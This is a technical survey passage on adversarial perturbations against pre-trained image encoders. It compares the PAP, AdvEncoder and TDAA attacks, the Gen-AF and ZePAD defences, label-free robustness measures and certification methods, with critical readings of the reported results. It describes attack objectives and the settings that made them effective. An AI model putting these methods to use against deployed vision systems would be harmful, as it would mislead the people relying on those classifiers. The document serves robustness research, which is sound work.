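Three attacks differ in their goals and in what the attacker needs. *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) computes a perturbation (PAP) from the encoder and its pre-training images. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which requires only the encoder and a surrogate dataset. TDAA, introduced in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), has the same requirements.

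| | PAP | AdvEncoder | TDAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | Known | Known | Known |
| Pre-training images | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Downstream task, images and classifier | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Perturbation | One for all images | One perturbation or patch for all images | A different one for each image |
| Augmented positives | None | None; the clean image takes the positive's place | None |
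| Negatives | None | Other surrogate images | None |
| An attack succeeds if the classifier | gives a wrong label | changes its answer | gives the label it gives the target image |

The success rates are not comparable because of the differences in the last row. Suppose a ten-class classifier labels 70% of clean images correctly. A perturbation with no effect would score 30% by Ban and Dong's count, 0% by AdvEncoder's and, if the classifier predicts each class equally often, 10% by TDAA's. The maximum also differs, since a perturbation that makes this classifier assign every image to the same class changes only about 90% of its predictions.

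### PAP: attacking the first layer

Ban and Dong wanted a perturbation that would still work after fine-tuning. They compared encoders' weights before and after fine-tuning and found that the early layers had changed least. In a convolutional network, these layers respond to edges and textures, which most image collections share. PAP therefore makes the output of the first layer, $f_1$, as large as possible:

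$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.05} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \|f_1(x+\delta)\|^2$$

The budget of 0.05 is about 13/255. Optimising this objective produces a pattern that strongly activates the first layer's filters, and the excess activation disturbs the later layers. The objective does not compare the attacked image with anything, including its clean version. The best-performing version also applies the objective to images of random noise with varying brightness and contrast, so that the pattern does not depend on ImageNet's colour statistics.

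The measurement behind the method is less reliable for convolutional networks, because Ban and Dong measured the total change in each layer and later layers have far more weights. The first layer of a standard ResNet-50 has about 9,400 weights, while some late layers have 2.4 million. If every weight changed by the same amount, the measured change in one of those late layers would be about 16 times as large as in the first. The similar trend they found in a vision transformer is better evidence because its blocks are all the same size.

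Attacking different parts of each network directly tested whether fine-tuning protects the later layers by changing them. Attacking earlier layers worked better on the ten downstream tasks, while attacking the middle layers worked best on ImageNet itself. This is the pattern one would expect if fine-tuning does protect the later layers this way.

Ban and Dong tested two SimCLRv2 encoders and one trained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image and is not contrastive. The table compares the error rates that PAP and the best older attack caused in these encoders after fine-tuning.

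| Encoder | Best older attack, average | PAP, average | PAP, lowest and highest of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 69.28% | 77.80% | 45.09% to 96.13% |
| ResNet-101, SimCLRv2 | 59.34% | 72.20% | 11.40% to 94.99% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 77.69% | 95.30% | 84.01% to 99.48% |

The attacks clearly failed in some cases, which the averages don't show. On photographs of house numbers, no attack gave the ResNet-101 an error rate above 15%, and some of those errors would have occurred without an attack. Ban and Dong saved each perturbation at four points during its computation and reported the best result. An attacker without downstream images could not tell which version to use, so error rates in a real attack would probably be somewhat lower.

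The best layer to attack depends on the encoder. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), a study of vision transformers, attacks the first layer of MAE but the eighth layer of both DINO and a supervised network.

### AdvEncoder: one perturbation or patch for many images

AdvEncoder attacks the encoder's final output with a contrastive loss. Write $u$ for the attacked image's vector after scaling to length one, $v_+$ for that of its clean version and $v_k$ for those of other surrogate images. The main term of the loss, which the attack minimises, is

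$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \frac{u \cdot v_+}{\tau} - \log \sum_k e^{u \cdot v_k/\tau}$$

Zhou, Hu and colleagues describe the clean and attacked versions as a negative pair, but in this formula the clean version takes the place that the positive has in NT-Xent. Minimising the term is almost the same as maximising NT-Xent. The only difference is that the sum leaves out the positive, which makes the direction of the attack

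$$-\nabla_u \mathcal{L}_{adv} = \frac{1}{\tau}(\bar v - v_+)$$

where $\bar v$ is again the weighted average of the negatives. The instance-wise attack of Kim and colleagues pushes in the same direction, but its gradient also has the factor $1-p_+$, which is close to zero while the encoder still matches the attacked image with its positive. When one perturbation has to serve many images, that factor would give the most influence to images the perturbation has already displaced. AdvEncoder's loss spreads the influence more evenly.

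A second term rewards changes to an image's high-frequency content:

$$\mathcal{L}_{hfc} = -\|H(x_{adv}) - H(x)\|_2$$

Here $H$ is a filter that keeps only the fine detail. Zhou, Hu and colleagues argue that an image can move far in representation space and still stay within its class. Because networks rely heavily on texture, changing it should be more likely to move the image out of its class. If the filter is linear, however, $H(x+\delta)-H(x)$ equals $H(\delta)$, so the term favours perturbations made of fine detail, regardless of the image. A third term keeps the perturbation small.

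AdvEncoder trains a generator network to produce the perturbation instead of adjusting its pixels directly. It feeds the network one fixed set of random numbers and trains it until its output lowers the combined loss across the surrogate images. The output is either a perturbation of at most 10/255 per pixel or a patch that replaces 3% of the image in the lower right corner. The patch is visible, but an attacker could print it and place it in front of a camera.

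Zhou, Hu and colleagues tested ResNet-18 encoders from 14 training methods, with CIFAR-10, STL-10, ImageNet and GTSRB (a set of German traffic signs) as downstream datasets. These are some of the average success rates:

| Training method | Perturbation, CIFAR-10 encoder | Perturbation, ImageNet encoder | Patch, CIFAR-10 encoder | Patch, ImageNet encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 66.74% | 73.26% | 93.62% | 93.26% |
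| MoCo v2+ | 61.02% | 72.61% | 91.13% | 92.96% |
| BYOL | 84.32% | 76.05% | 89.99% | 93.79% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.26% | 73.44% | 90.93% | 91.39% |
| Supervised contrastive | 88.35% | 66.88% | 81.89% | 93.38% |

Zhou, Hu and colleagues conclude that SimCLR and MoCo are relatively robust and that supervised contrastive learning is relatively weak. For perturbations, this holds only for the encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Of the 14 ImageNet encoders, the supervised contrastive one was the most robust to perturbations. The patch did similar damage to all 14.

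On CIFAR-10, the patch changed 88% to 92% of predictions for every ImageNet encoder, close to the 90% expected if the classifier assigned every image to the same class. This fits a plot by Zhou, Hu and colleagues that shows attacked images forming a single cluster far from the clean ones. The attack seems to replace the image's content with its own, although the attacker does not choose where the cluster lies.

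The averages also include easy cases in which the surrogate images came from the pre-training or downstream dataset. A stricter test used ImageNet encoders, CIFAR-10 as the surrogate dataset and STL-10 as the downstream dataset. In this test, AdvEncoder's perturbation changed 55.87% of predictions with SimCLR and 61.67% with DINO. PAP's best results were 53.56% and 30.55%, so AdvEncoder's lead was small on SimCLR but clear on DINO. PAP was at a disadvantage because it had to use CIFAR-10 images instead of the pre-training images it was designed for.

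AdvEncoder also harms image search. Against a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, its perturbation reduced retrieval accuracy for traffic signs from 88.53% to 45.56%, and its patch reduced it to 13.63%.

### TDAA: matching a chosen image

An attacker who uses TDAA picks a "threat image" $x_t$ and tries to make the encoder represent every other image as it represents that one. A generator network $G$ takes in each image and produces a perturbation for it, $\delta = G(x)$. Training the generator minimises

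$$2\,\|E(x+\delta) - E(x_t)\|_2 + \|\delta\|_2$$

where $E$ is the encoder. If the two representations were identical, any classifier that received only the encoder's output would have to give both images the same label. The attacker can therefore aim at a label without knowing the task. But the attacker may not know what that label will be, since a classifier of vehicles would assign some vehicle label even to a threat image of a cow.

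Lei, Yang and colleagues call TDAA the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, but its objective is older. Sabour and colleagues' guide-image attack also minimised the distance to a chosen image's representation, and in 2022 Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested whether attacked images could impersonate others. TDAA adds a generator that produces a perturbation without a new search for each image, and an evaluation on unknown downstream tasks.

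The main tests used a single threat image and ten ResNet-18 encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average share of attacked images that received the threat image's label. Animals-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animal.

| Attacker's images | CIFAR-10 classifier | STL-10 classifier | Animals-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 93.35% | 60.83% |
| STL-10 | 99.31% | 94.79% | 88.63% |
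| Animals-10 | 99.43% | 95.43% | 97.74% |

The generator's success depends on its training images. When it was trained on CIFAR-10, its success rate on Animals-10 ranged from 21.20% against MoCo v3 to 98.25% against supervised contrastive learning. The choice of threat image mattered less. With nine other threat images, all tested against the supervised contrastive encoder, average success was between 84% and 100%. Against CLIP, TDAA succeeded at least 97% of the time in eight of nine dataset combinations and 67.67% of the time in the other.

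TDAA's perturbations may be larger than AdvEncoder's. The experimental settings do not specify a per-pixel budget, and Lei, Yang and colleagues report that the changes became noticeable when they raised the weight on matching the threat image from 2 to 5. These success rates are therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve with a budget of 8/255 or 10/255.

The attack needed a separate perturbation for each image. When Lei, Yang and colleagues optimised one shared perturbation instead, average success fell from 99.98% to 34.94% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.97% to 9.13%, about chance level, on Animals-10. Images have different representations, so each needs a different perturbation to reach the same target. An untargeted attack like AdvEncoder is easier because it can move representations to any distant point.

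The attack was also tested with other measures of distance. With cosine similarity, its success rate was 100% on some encoders and zero on others. One likely reason is that cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, which is partly why FARE uses squared distance.

A contrastive loss succeeded only 10% to 12% of the time, again close to chance. Lei, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of natural negatives, since every image has the same target. If they took the negatives from the other images' targets, as a standard implementation would, all the candidates in the loss were the same threat image. The candidates would score equally whatever the perturbation, so the loss would be constant and the gradient zero. The failure would then reflect how they chose the negatives rather than a general weakness of contrastive losses in targeted attacks.

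### Fine-tuning and transfer to other encoders

All three attacks can survive fine-tuning. PAP's results above come from fine-tuned encoders. Zhou, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of MoCo v2+ encoders and report that AdvEncoder remained effective. TDAA's average success rate on six encoders fine-tuned for STL-10 ranged from 84.26% to 100%, with SimCLR at 99.77%. ReSSL, another self-supervised method, had the largest drop. With CIFAR-10 as the attacker's images, success on ReSSL fell from 98.93% before fine-tuning to 70.65% after.

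Lei, Yang and colleagues attribute this persistence to how little fine-tuning changes the encoder, so longer or more aggressive fine-tuning might offer more protection. *Downstream Transfer Attack* supports their explanation by comparing the eighth-layer features that a pre-trained encoder and its fine-tuned copy compute for the same image. Fine-tuning changed these features less for attacked images than for clean ones.

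Transfer between encoders is less reliable. Lei, Yang and colleagues trained TDAA's generator on one encoder and tested it on eight others, all ResNet-18s evaluated on CIFAR-10. Success averaged about 81% when the generator was trained on SimCLR and 56% when it was trained on SwAV. Perturbations made for SimCLR worked 99.87% of the time on SwAV but only 19.59% on VIbCReg, a relative of VICReg. The shared architecture probably makes transfer easier. AdvEncoder's perturbations also transferred between training methods and pre-training datasets in tests on traffic signs.

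### Defences for people who use public encoders

Someone who builds on a public encoder cannot redo its pre-training but can change the input images or the downstream training. Zhou, Hu and colleagues tried adding noise to the images, fine-tuning the encoder, pruning up to 70% of its weights, and adversarially training the encoder on ImageNet. None of these stopped AdvEncoder. Adversarial training made the perturbation slightly less effective, but a stronger attack overcame it. Training against small changes to every pixel does not prepare a network for a patch, which changes a few pixels a lot, so it is unsurprising that the patch remained as effective as before.

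The follow-up study by Zhou, Li and colleagues tested similar defences on traffic signs against both AdvEncoder and PAP:

- Nineteen image distortions, such as blur and compression, left AdvEncoder with a success rate above 40% even at their strongest settings. Some did more harm than good. The mildest level of fog or snow reduced clean accuracy by more than 50%.
- Pruning barely weakened the attacks until at least 60% of the weights were gone, by which point clean accuracy had fallen by nearly 30%.
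- Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the encoder, left average success above 50%.
- Adversarial training of the final layer alone also left it above 50%, because the attacker still knew the frozen encoder underneath.

Zhou, Li and colleagues then proposed Gen-AF, which fine-tunes the encoder on attacked images in two stages. In the first, the encoder learns much more slowly than the classifier, and an extra loss term preserves the relative positions of clean images. In the second, Gen-AF trains only the layers that contribute least to robustness, using clean images to recover accuracy. Unlike FARE, Gen-AF needs labels from the downstream task.

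### ZePAD: combining three encoders

In February 2026, Lei, Yang and Zhang proposed ZePAD in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Take the public encoder to be protected and a second public encoder from a different training method, usually BYOL.
2. Fine-tune both on attacked images, with an extra loss that keeps the distances between attacked images close to the distances between their clean versions.
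3. Train a third encoder with SimCLR on clean local images only.
4. Train a small classifier on each encoder, and average the three classifiers' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

A classifier whose highest class probability is $m$ gets a weight proportional to $m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$, so one with a highest probability of 90% gets about six times the weight of one at 50%. Lei, Yang and Zhang expect the clean encoder to be the most confident on ordinary images and the fine-tuned ones to be the most confident on attacked images.

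They compared ZePAD with other defences on STL-10, using a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on ImageNet and attacks at 10/255:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AdvEncoder | Accuracy under PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.14% | 46.23% | – |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 22.19% | 19.04% | 20.97% |
| TRADES | 50.79% | 50.66% | 50.59% |
| Gen-AF | 68.69% | 62.28% | 65.48% |
| ZePAD | 82.07% | 73.26% | 72.10% |

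ZePAD had the highest accuracy in every column, but some of the methods it was compared with look weak. Adversarial training with PGD reached only 22.19% on clean images, whereas Luo and colleagues' supervised version reached 29.21% on STL-10 even under AutoAttack. Lei, Yang and Zhang write that Gen-AF lowers clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. In their own test, however, the undefended encoder scored 66.14%, so by that measure Gen-AF raised clean accuracy slightly.

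The "zero-sacrifice" claim needs a similar qualification. ZePAD raised clean accuracy on house numbers from 65.15% to 94.35%, averaged over 11 encoders pre-trained on ImageNet. But the undefended system used a frozen encoder, while ZePAD fine-tuned two encoders and trained a third on the downstream images. When the encoders had already been pre-trained on the downstream dataset, CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by only 0.23 points. The gain on house numbers probably comes from the extra training rather than the defence itself.

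One round of adversarial fine-tuning can serve several tasks, though with lower accuracy under attack than fine-tuning on each task's own data. For encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on traffic signs under the AdvEncoder attack was 17.22% without a defence, 55.00% after adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and 74.93% after fine-tuning on the traffic signs themselves.

Much of the protection comes from using encoders that the attacker did not target, because a perturbation made for one encoder often fails on another, as TDAA's transfer results show. In a test on Animals-10 with a DINO encoder, accuracy under attack was 35.46% without a defence. Combining three encoders without any adversarial training raised it to 59.40%, and adversarial fine-tuning raised it further to 74.71%. The combination alone accounted for about 60% of the improvement.

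This protection depends on what the attacker knows. In the main tests, the attacker knows how the protected encoder was trained and on which images. Lei, Yang and Zhang also ran a test they call white-box, in which the attacker has both public encoders. Average accuracy under AdvEncoder was still 80.05% on CIFAR-10, but on a set of 20 ImageNet classes it was 52.35%, ten points lower than in the main test.

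Even this attacker works from the public versions of the encoders and does not know the fine-tuned weights, the locally trained encoder or the weighting rule. An attacker who had them could run PGD through all three encoders and their weighted average at once. Kim and colleagues' defence of averaging over augmented views lost about seven points when they attacked it in this way. Lei, Yang and Zhang report no such test against an attacker who has a copy of the finished system, so their results show only that ZePAD resists perturbations made for public encoders.

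The ZePAD paper tests its defence against five attacks, all untargeted. The TDAA attack appeared three months later, from a team that included three of the same researchers, but neither paper tests TDAA against ZePAD.

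## Measuring an attack's success without labels

An attack on a contrastive loss nearly always raises the loss, because every step is chosen to do so, and the increase doesn't show that the attack has done any harm. The distance a representation moves is also hard to interpret, since 5 units may be a drastic change for one encoder and a trivial one for another whose vectors are ten times as long.

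Most researchers measure an attack's success by attaching a classifier trained on labels and counting its errors, but the result then depends on the classifier and the task. Neither Ho and Vasconcelos's 20% loss nor the flat row in Kim and colleagues' transfer test shows how much damage the attack itself did. Çağatan and colleagues found that the average advantage of self-supervised encoders on ImageNet shrank in image segmentation and object detection. Someone who publishes an encoder can't test every task that others will use it for.

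### Comparing an attacked image with other images

Petrov and Kwiatkowska use the other images in a dataset as the yardstick. Let $f$ be the encoder, $d$ a distance between representations, and $\hat{x}$ the version of image $x$, within the perturbation budget, whose representation lies furthest from the original. The breakaway risk is

$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\big[\, d(f(\hat{x}), f(x')) < d(f(\hat{x}), f(x)) \,\big]$$

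This is the chance that the attacked image lies nearer to a randomly drawn image $x'$ than to its own original.

The overlap risk concerns two images that an attacker moves toward each other. With $x_{\to x'}$ for image $x$ after an attack that brings it as close as possible to $x'$, it is

$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\big[\, d(f(x), f(x'_{\to x})) < d(f(x), f(x_{\to x'})) \,\big]$$

An overlap means that the altered $x'$ now matches the clean $x$ better than the altered $x$ does.

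Neither definition uses classes, so the encoder fails even if an attack only moves the representation of one dog image past that of another. Petrov and Kwiatkowska defend this by arguing that a person can't tell $\hat{x}$ from $x$, so $\hat{x}$ should stay closer to $x$ than to any other image, however similar. Like DeACL's training, both measures are stricter than necessary for telling cats from dogs.

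They add several related measures:

- Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of attacked images whose nearest clean image in the whole dataset is still their own original.
- The universal quantile is the share of pairs of clean images that lie no further apart than the attack moved the representation. At 99%, the attack has moved the image further than the distance between almost any two photographs.
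- The relative quantile, used for targeted attacks, is the remaining distance to the target divided by the original distance. Despite its name, it is a simple ratio.
- The adversarial margin is the right-hand distance in the overlap formula subtracted from the left-hand one, then divided by the distance between the two clean images. It is negative when they overlap.

A made-up encoder outputs a single number and gives three photographs the values A = 0, B = 3 and C = 10. An untargeted attack that can shift any value by 2 moves them up to 2, 5 and 12. The altered A is now 1 away from B but 2 away from its original, so it has broken away. This happens in only one of the six ordered pairs of photographs, so the breakaway risk is 1/6, or 17%. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is 2/3, because the altered B and C are still closest to their own originals.

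If the attacker instead moves A and B toward each other, they land on 2 and 1. The altered B is then closer to the clean A than the altered A is, so they overlap, with a margin of (1 − 2)/3, or −33%. C is too far from both to overlap with either, so the overlap risk is 1/3. The universal quantile is 0% because the shift of 2 is smaller than all the clean distances (3, 7 and 10), even though it carried A past the midpoint between A and B. Unlike the universal quantile, breakaway and overlap risk account for how crowded the space around an image is.

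### PGD without labels

Computing these risks requires the worst perturbation, which nobody can find exactly for a deep network. Petrov and Kwiatkowska approximate it with a label-free form of PGD that they call U-PGD. The untargeted version increases the distance from the clean representation:

$$x_0 = \mathrm{clip}(x + u), \qquad x_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\Pi\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i}\, d(f(x_i), f(x)))\big)\Big)$$

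Here $u$ is random noise drawn uniformly from the whole budget, and "clip" keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The targeted version replaces $f(x)$ with the representation of a chosen image and reverses the sign of the step, so the distance shrinks. Both versions also work on non-contrastive encoders.

The untargeted attack needs the random start because its loss has zero gradient at the clean image, as in other untargeted attacks without negatives. A targeted attack has a nonzero gradient there because its target's representation differs from the clean image's, but Petrov and Kwiatkowska start it from noise too.

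Their settings make some of the attacks weak. Most tests use a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, but a step of only 0.001. Five steps can therefore move a pixel by at most a tenth of the budget, and even 50 steps can't move it from one end of the allowed range to the other. Doubling the budget to 0.10 made the targeted attack slightly less effective against every ordinary ResNet-50 encoder they tested, at every number of steps. A well-optimised attack can't get worse with a larger budget, because every perturbation allowed before is still allowed. The attack probably got worse because the larger budget brings more starting noise, which the small steps fail to remove.

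### No encoder was best on every measure

Petrov and Kwiatkowska compared six self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders and a supervised one on PASS, a large collection of photographs without people. The self-supervised encoders include PixPro, which matches individual locations between two views, AMDIM, which maximises the mutual information between views, and a version of MoCo that uses negatives stripped of recognisable content.

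| Encoder | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Universal quantile, 5 untargeted steps | Impersonation, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.120% | 92.5% | 98.7% | 89.9% |
| SimCLR v2 | 0.039% | 45.6% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| MoCo v2 | 0.254% | 91.8% | 65.1% | 76.4% |
| MoCo, altered negatives | 0.211% | 93.5% | 46.8% | 85.6% |
| SimSiam | 0.146% | 40.7% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| PixPro | 0.190% | 39.6% | 14.4% | 86.7% |
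| AMDIM | 0.414% | 34.3% | 81.3% | 91.0% |

Lower values are better in every column. The last column comes from a separate test with labels, described below. AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk but the highest breakaway risk. SimCLR had the lowest breakaway risk, and PixPro had the lowest quantile. After 50 untargeted steps, the quantile was 99.9% for all seven encoders, so it distinguished them only when the attack was weak.

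The breakaway risks are averages over all the other images in the dataset, so even a small risk can represent many images. In a collection of a million photographs, SimCLR's 0.039% would mean that, on average, about 390 lie closer to an attacked image than its original does. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was at most 0.1% for every encoder in the table, so almost every attacked image was no longer the closest match to its original.

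A masked autoencoder built on a vision transformer did better on overlap, at 19.8%. Petrov and Kwiatkowska write that it also had the lowest breakaway risk of the ordinary encoders, but its risk of 0.238% is about six times SimCLR's.

### Adversarial training and the impersonation test

Petrov and Kwiatkowska then fine-tuned MoCo v2 on attacked images for ten more passes through ImageNet. They made three versions, one for each attack: targeted U-PGD, untargeted U-PGD, and PGD on MoCo v2's own contrastive loss.

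An impersonation test checks whether the label-free measures correspond to harm in practice. The attacker has the encoder but not the classifier built on it. The attacker takes a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, and alters each until its representation is as close as possible to the other's. A linear probe trained on clean ImageNet images then classifies the altered photographs. The attack never uses the probe, and the test includes only photographs that the probe classified correctly before they were altered.

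| | Ordinary MoCo v2 | Targeted | Untargeted | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, linear probe | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Impersonation, 3 steps | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Impersonation, 10 steps | 62.8% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
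| Impersonation, 50 steps | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

All the label-free measures improved, and they improved most for the version trained with the contrastive loss. Even the worst of the three versions beat the best ordinary encoder on almost every measure. Petrov and Kwiatkowska claim it did so on all of them, but the targeted version's breakaway risk of 0.049% is higher than ordinary SimCLR's.

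Adversarial training halved the success rate of impersonation after three steps but barely reduced it after 50. The targeted version had an overlap risk of zero, yet images of cats and dogs impersonated each other as often as before.

The attacks differ in strength, which is part of the explanation. To estimate overlap risk, Petrov and Kwiatkowska ran ten steps of 0.001. Their published impersonation examples used steps ten times as large and a budget of 0.10, about 26/255. If the reported rates use the same settings, the zero means only that a weak attack failed. The two tests also define success differently. An overlap requires one image to pass another, whereas an impersonation requires only that the representation cross the classifier's boundary, which may be much closer.

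Two other results suggest that overlap risk poorly predicts how often a strong attack achieves impersonation. Among the ordinary ResNet-50 encoders, AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk but the highest impersonation rate after 50 steps, and MoCo v2 had the lowest impersonation rate despite an overlap risk above 90%. Fine-tuning MoCo v3, which uses a vision transformer, cut its overlap risk from 62.8% to between 4.4% and 9.6%, but impersonation after 50 steps rose from 90.2% to over 95%, and breakaway risk also rose. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suspect that a low learning rate made this training too mild, but mild training would more plausibly produce a small benefit than raise impersonation and breakaway risk.

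Adversarial training did change what a successful impersonation looks like. The perturbations resembled noise on ordinary MoCo v2. On its three fine-tuned versions, they distorted the picture more noticeably and sometimes resembled features of the target animal, which would make them easier for a person to spot. The fine-tuned versions of MoCo v3 did not show this benefit.

### Guaranteeing how far a representation can move

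All these estimates depend on the attack, and a better attack could reveal larger risks. Certification avoids this problem by proving a limit that holds for every perturbation up to a given size.

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, gave such a method for networks whose output is something other than a class. It replaces the encoder $f$ with a smoothed version $\bar{f}$. To compute $\bar{f}(x)$, add random Gaussian noise to the image many times, encode every noisy copy, and return the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the resulting representations. A few extreme outputs can't move this centre, because the ball can leave them out. The guarantee has the form

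$$\|x' - x\|_2 \le \epsilon_1 \;\Rightarrow\; d(\bar{f}(x), \bar{f}(x')) \le \epsilon_2$$

The user picks the size $\epsilon_1$ of the perturbation, and the method computes $\epsilon_2$ for that image.

For the proof, suppose a ball of radius $R$ around $\bar{f}(x)$ also contains more than half of the outputs for noisy copies of the attacked image $x'$. Since $\bar{f}(x')$ is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of those outputs, that ball's radius is at most $R$. The two balls share at least one output, so their centres are at most $2R$ apart.

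Finding $R$ requires only the clean image. Shifting an image by $\epsilon_1$ changes the distribution of its noisy copies by a known amount, so a ball that holds a large enough share of the outputs for $x$ must still hold half for any allowed $x'$. The required share is $\Phi(\epsilon_1/\sigma)$, ignoring a small allowance for sampling error, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\epsilon_1$ equals $\sigma$, the ball must hold 84% of the outputs. Because the exact centre is hard to compute, Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which loosens the limit from $2R$ to $3R$. In their experiments, the guarantee holds with 99% probability.

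Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied this method with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 noisy copies of each of 200 images. They report smaller certified radii for all three fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 than for the original. They define the radius as that of a ball containing half of the noisy outputs for the clean image. This measures the spread under random noise, but bounding how far an attack can move the output requires Kumar and Goldstein's larger ball.

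They also certified linear probes, which use labels. The fine-tuned encoders had about three times the certified accuracy of ordinary MoCo v2 when predictions had to stay correct under every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ size up to 0.935. This limit is much tighter than a typical per-pixel budget. Changing each of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.05 gives an $\ell_2$ size of 19.4, so the certificate doesn't cover most of the perturbations that U-PGD may use. It also applies only to the smoothed system, so a developer who uses the original encoder without the noise gets no guarantee.

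### Certifying an image against one negative

Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, a different pair of researchers from the Wang and Liu who analysed the temperature, certify the original encoder. They take an image $x$ and one negative $x_k$, and ask how large a per-pixel budget must be before some perturbation makes $x$ more similar to $x_k$ than to its own clean version. If $v$ and $v_k$ are the two clean vectors scaled to length one, the encoder withstands an altered image $x'$ as long as

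$$(v - v_k)\cdot f(x') > 0$$

Since $v$ and $v_k$ are fixed, the left side is a linear layer on top of the encoder, and its sign works like the decision of a two-class classifier. Existing verification software for classifiers therefore works here without labels. One such program, CROWN, computes bounds on the neurons' values, layer by layer, that hold for every image within the budget. If the lower bound on the final value is above zero, no perturbation within that budget succeeds. A search over budgets then finds the largest one that the program can certify.

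This is closely related to breakaway risk, but a breakaway test tries one perturbation per image, and the certificate covers them all. The two kinds of certificate also make different promises:

| | Center smoothing | Wang and Liu's method |
|---|---|---|
| Which encoder | A smoothed version | The original |
| Limit on the perturbation | $\ell_2$ size | Change per pixel |
| What it guarantees | The representation moves no further than a computed distance | The image stays more similar to itself than to one chosen negative |
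| Certainty | 99% probability | Complete |
| Networks tested without labels | ResNet-50 and transformers | Small convolutional networks |

A verifier's failure to certify a pair does not prove that an attack exists. For one encoder trained with RoCL on CIFAR-10, PGD failed on all 100 test pairs, but CROWN certified only 34 of them and a stronger verifier certified 55. The other 45 pairs remained undecided. Longer or better attacks might break some of them, and a tighter verifier might certify others.

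Wang and Liu found that the average certified radius and the robust accuracy of a linear classifier both grew when they trained encoders against larger perturbations, so the radius ranked encoders from the same training method sensibly. Its absolute size is less informative because each radius is an average over 20 negatives, which can be large even when the nearest negative is easy to reach. For 500 CIFAR-10 images and one adversarially trained encoder, most radii were near 0.07, or 18/255, more than twice the perturbation budget in most robustness tests. Blurry images tended to have smaller radii than clear ones.

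Wang and Liu also present a theorem that the encoder's robust radius is an upper bound on that of a classifier built on it. They conclude that a larger encoder radius implies a more robust classifier, but a higher upper bound allows a larger classifier radius without guaranteeing one. The proof also assumes that the negative belongs to the other class, so the bound can fail for a false negative. *RVCL* (Wang and Liu, 2023) extended the framework with probabilistic verification.

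### Does the image contain the target?

The usual sign that a targeted attack has succeeded is a high similarity between the image and the target, as measured by the attacked encoder. Yang and Zhou's October 2026 preprint, *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, examined whether other models can recognise the target too. They studied encoders trained on captioned images, where the target is a text such as a class name. The attack raised an image's similarity to the target text and lowered its similarity to the text for its true class.

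They evaluated the attack mainly with a separate ResNet-50, which was trained with ImageNet labels and not used in the attack. For each image, they measured how much the attack raised this classifier's score for the target class relative to its scores for all other classes. An attack that only scrambles an image might raise many scores, so they subtracted the average rise for 16 randomly chosen classes. They call the remainder independent target evidence.

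To interpret this number, Yang and Zhou blended ordinary photographs with real photographs of the target class. The judge's evidence rose steadily with the target photograph's share of the blend. Before running the main attacks, they set the reference level at 5.37, the value for an equal blend.

They attacked six encoders. Besides ordinary CLIP, these were four versions of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images (FARE, TeCoA, PMG and one using a TRADES-style loss) and SigLIP, whose training loss scores image and caption pairs separately. The results for 300 image and target pairs per encoder, at the very large budget of 64/255, were:

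| Encoder | Similarity to the target text | Independent evidence | Target among the judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 0.38 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| TRADES | 0.32 | 4.30 | 21.3% |
| PMG | 0.32 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TeCoA | 0.32 | 4.98 | 26.7% |

The attack on ordinary CLIP produced the highest similarity but almost no evidence detectable by another model. Yang and Zhou had predicted that higher similarity would go with less evidence across the six encoders. Contrary to this prediction, SigLIP had the lowest values of both, and the correlation was close to zero.

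Similarity was more informative within a single robust encoder. For FARE and TeCoA, images whose similarity to the target rose more also tended to show more independent evidence, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. Squaring these gives 6% to 26%, so similarity left most of the variation in the evidence unexplained. For ordinary CLIP, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0. In a separate test on CLIP, running PGD for 100 steps instead of the original 20-step attack raised similarity from 0.49 to 0.63, while the evidence fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

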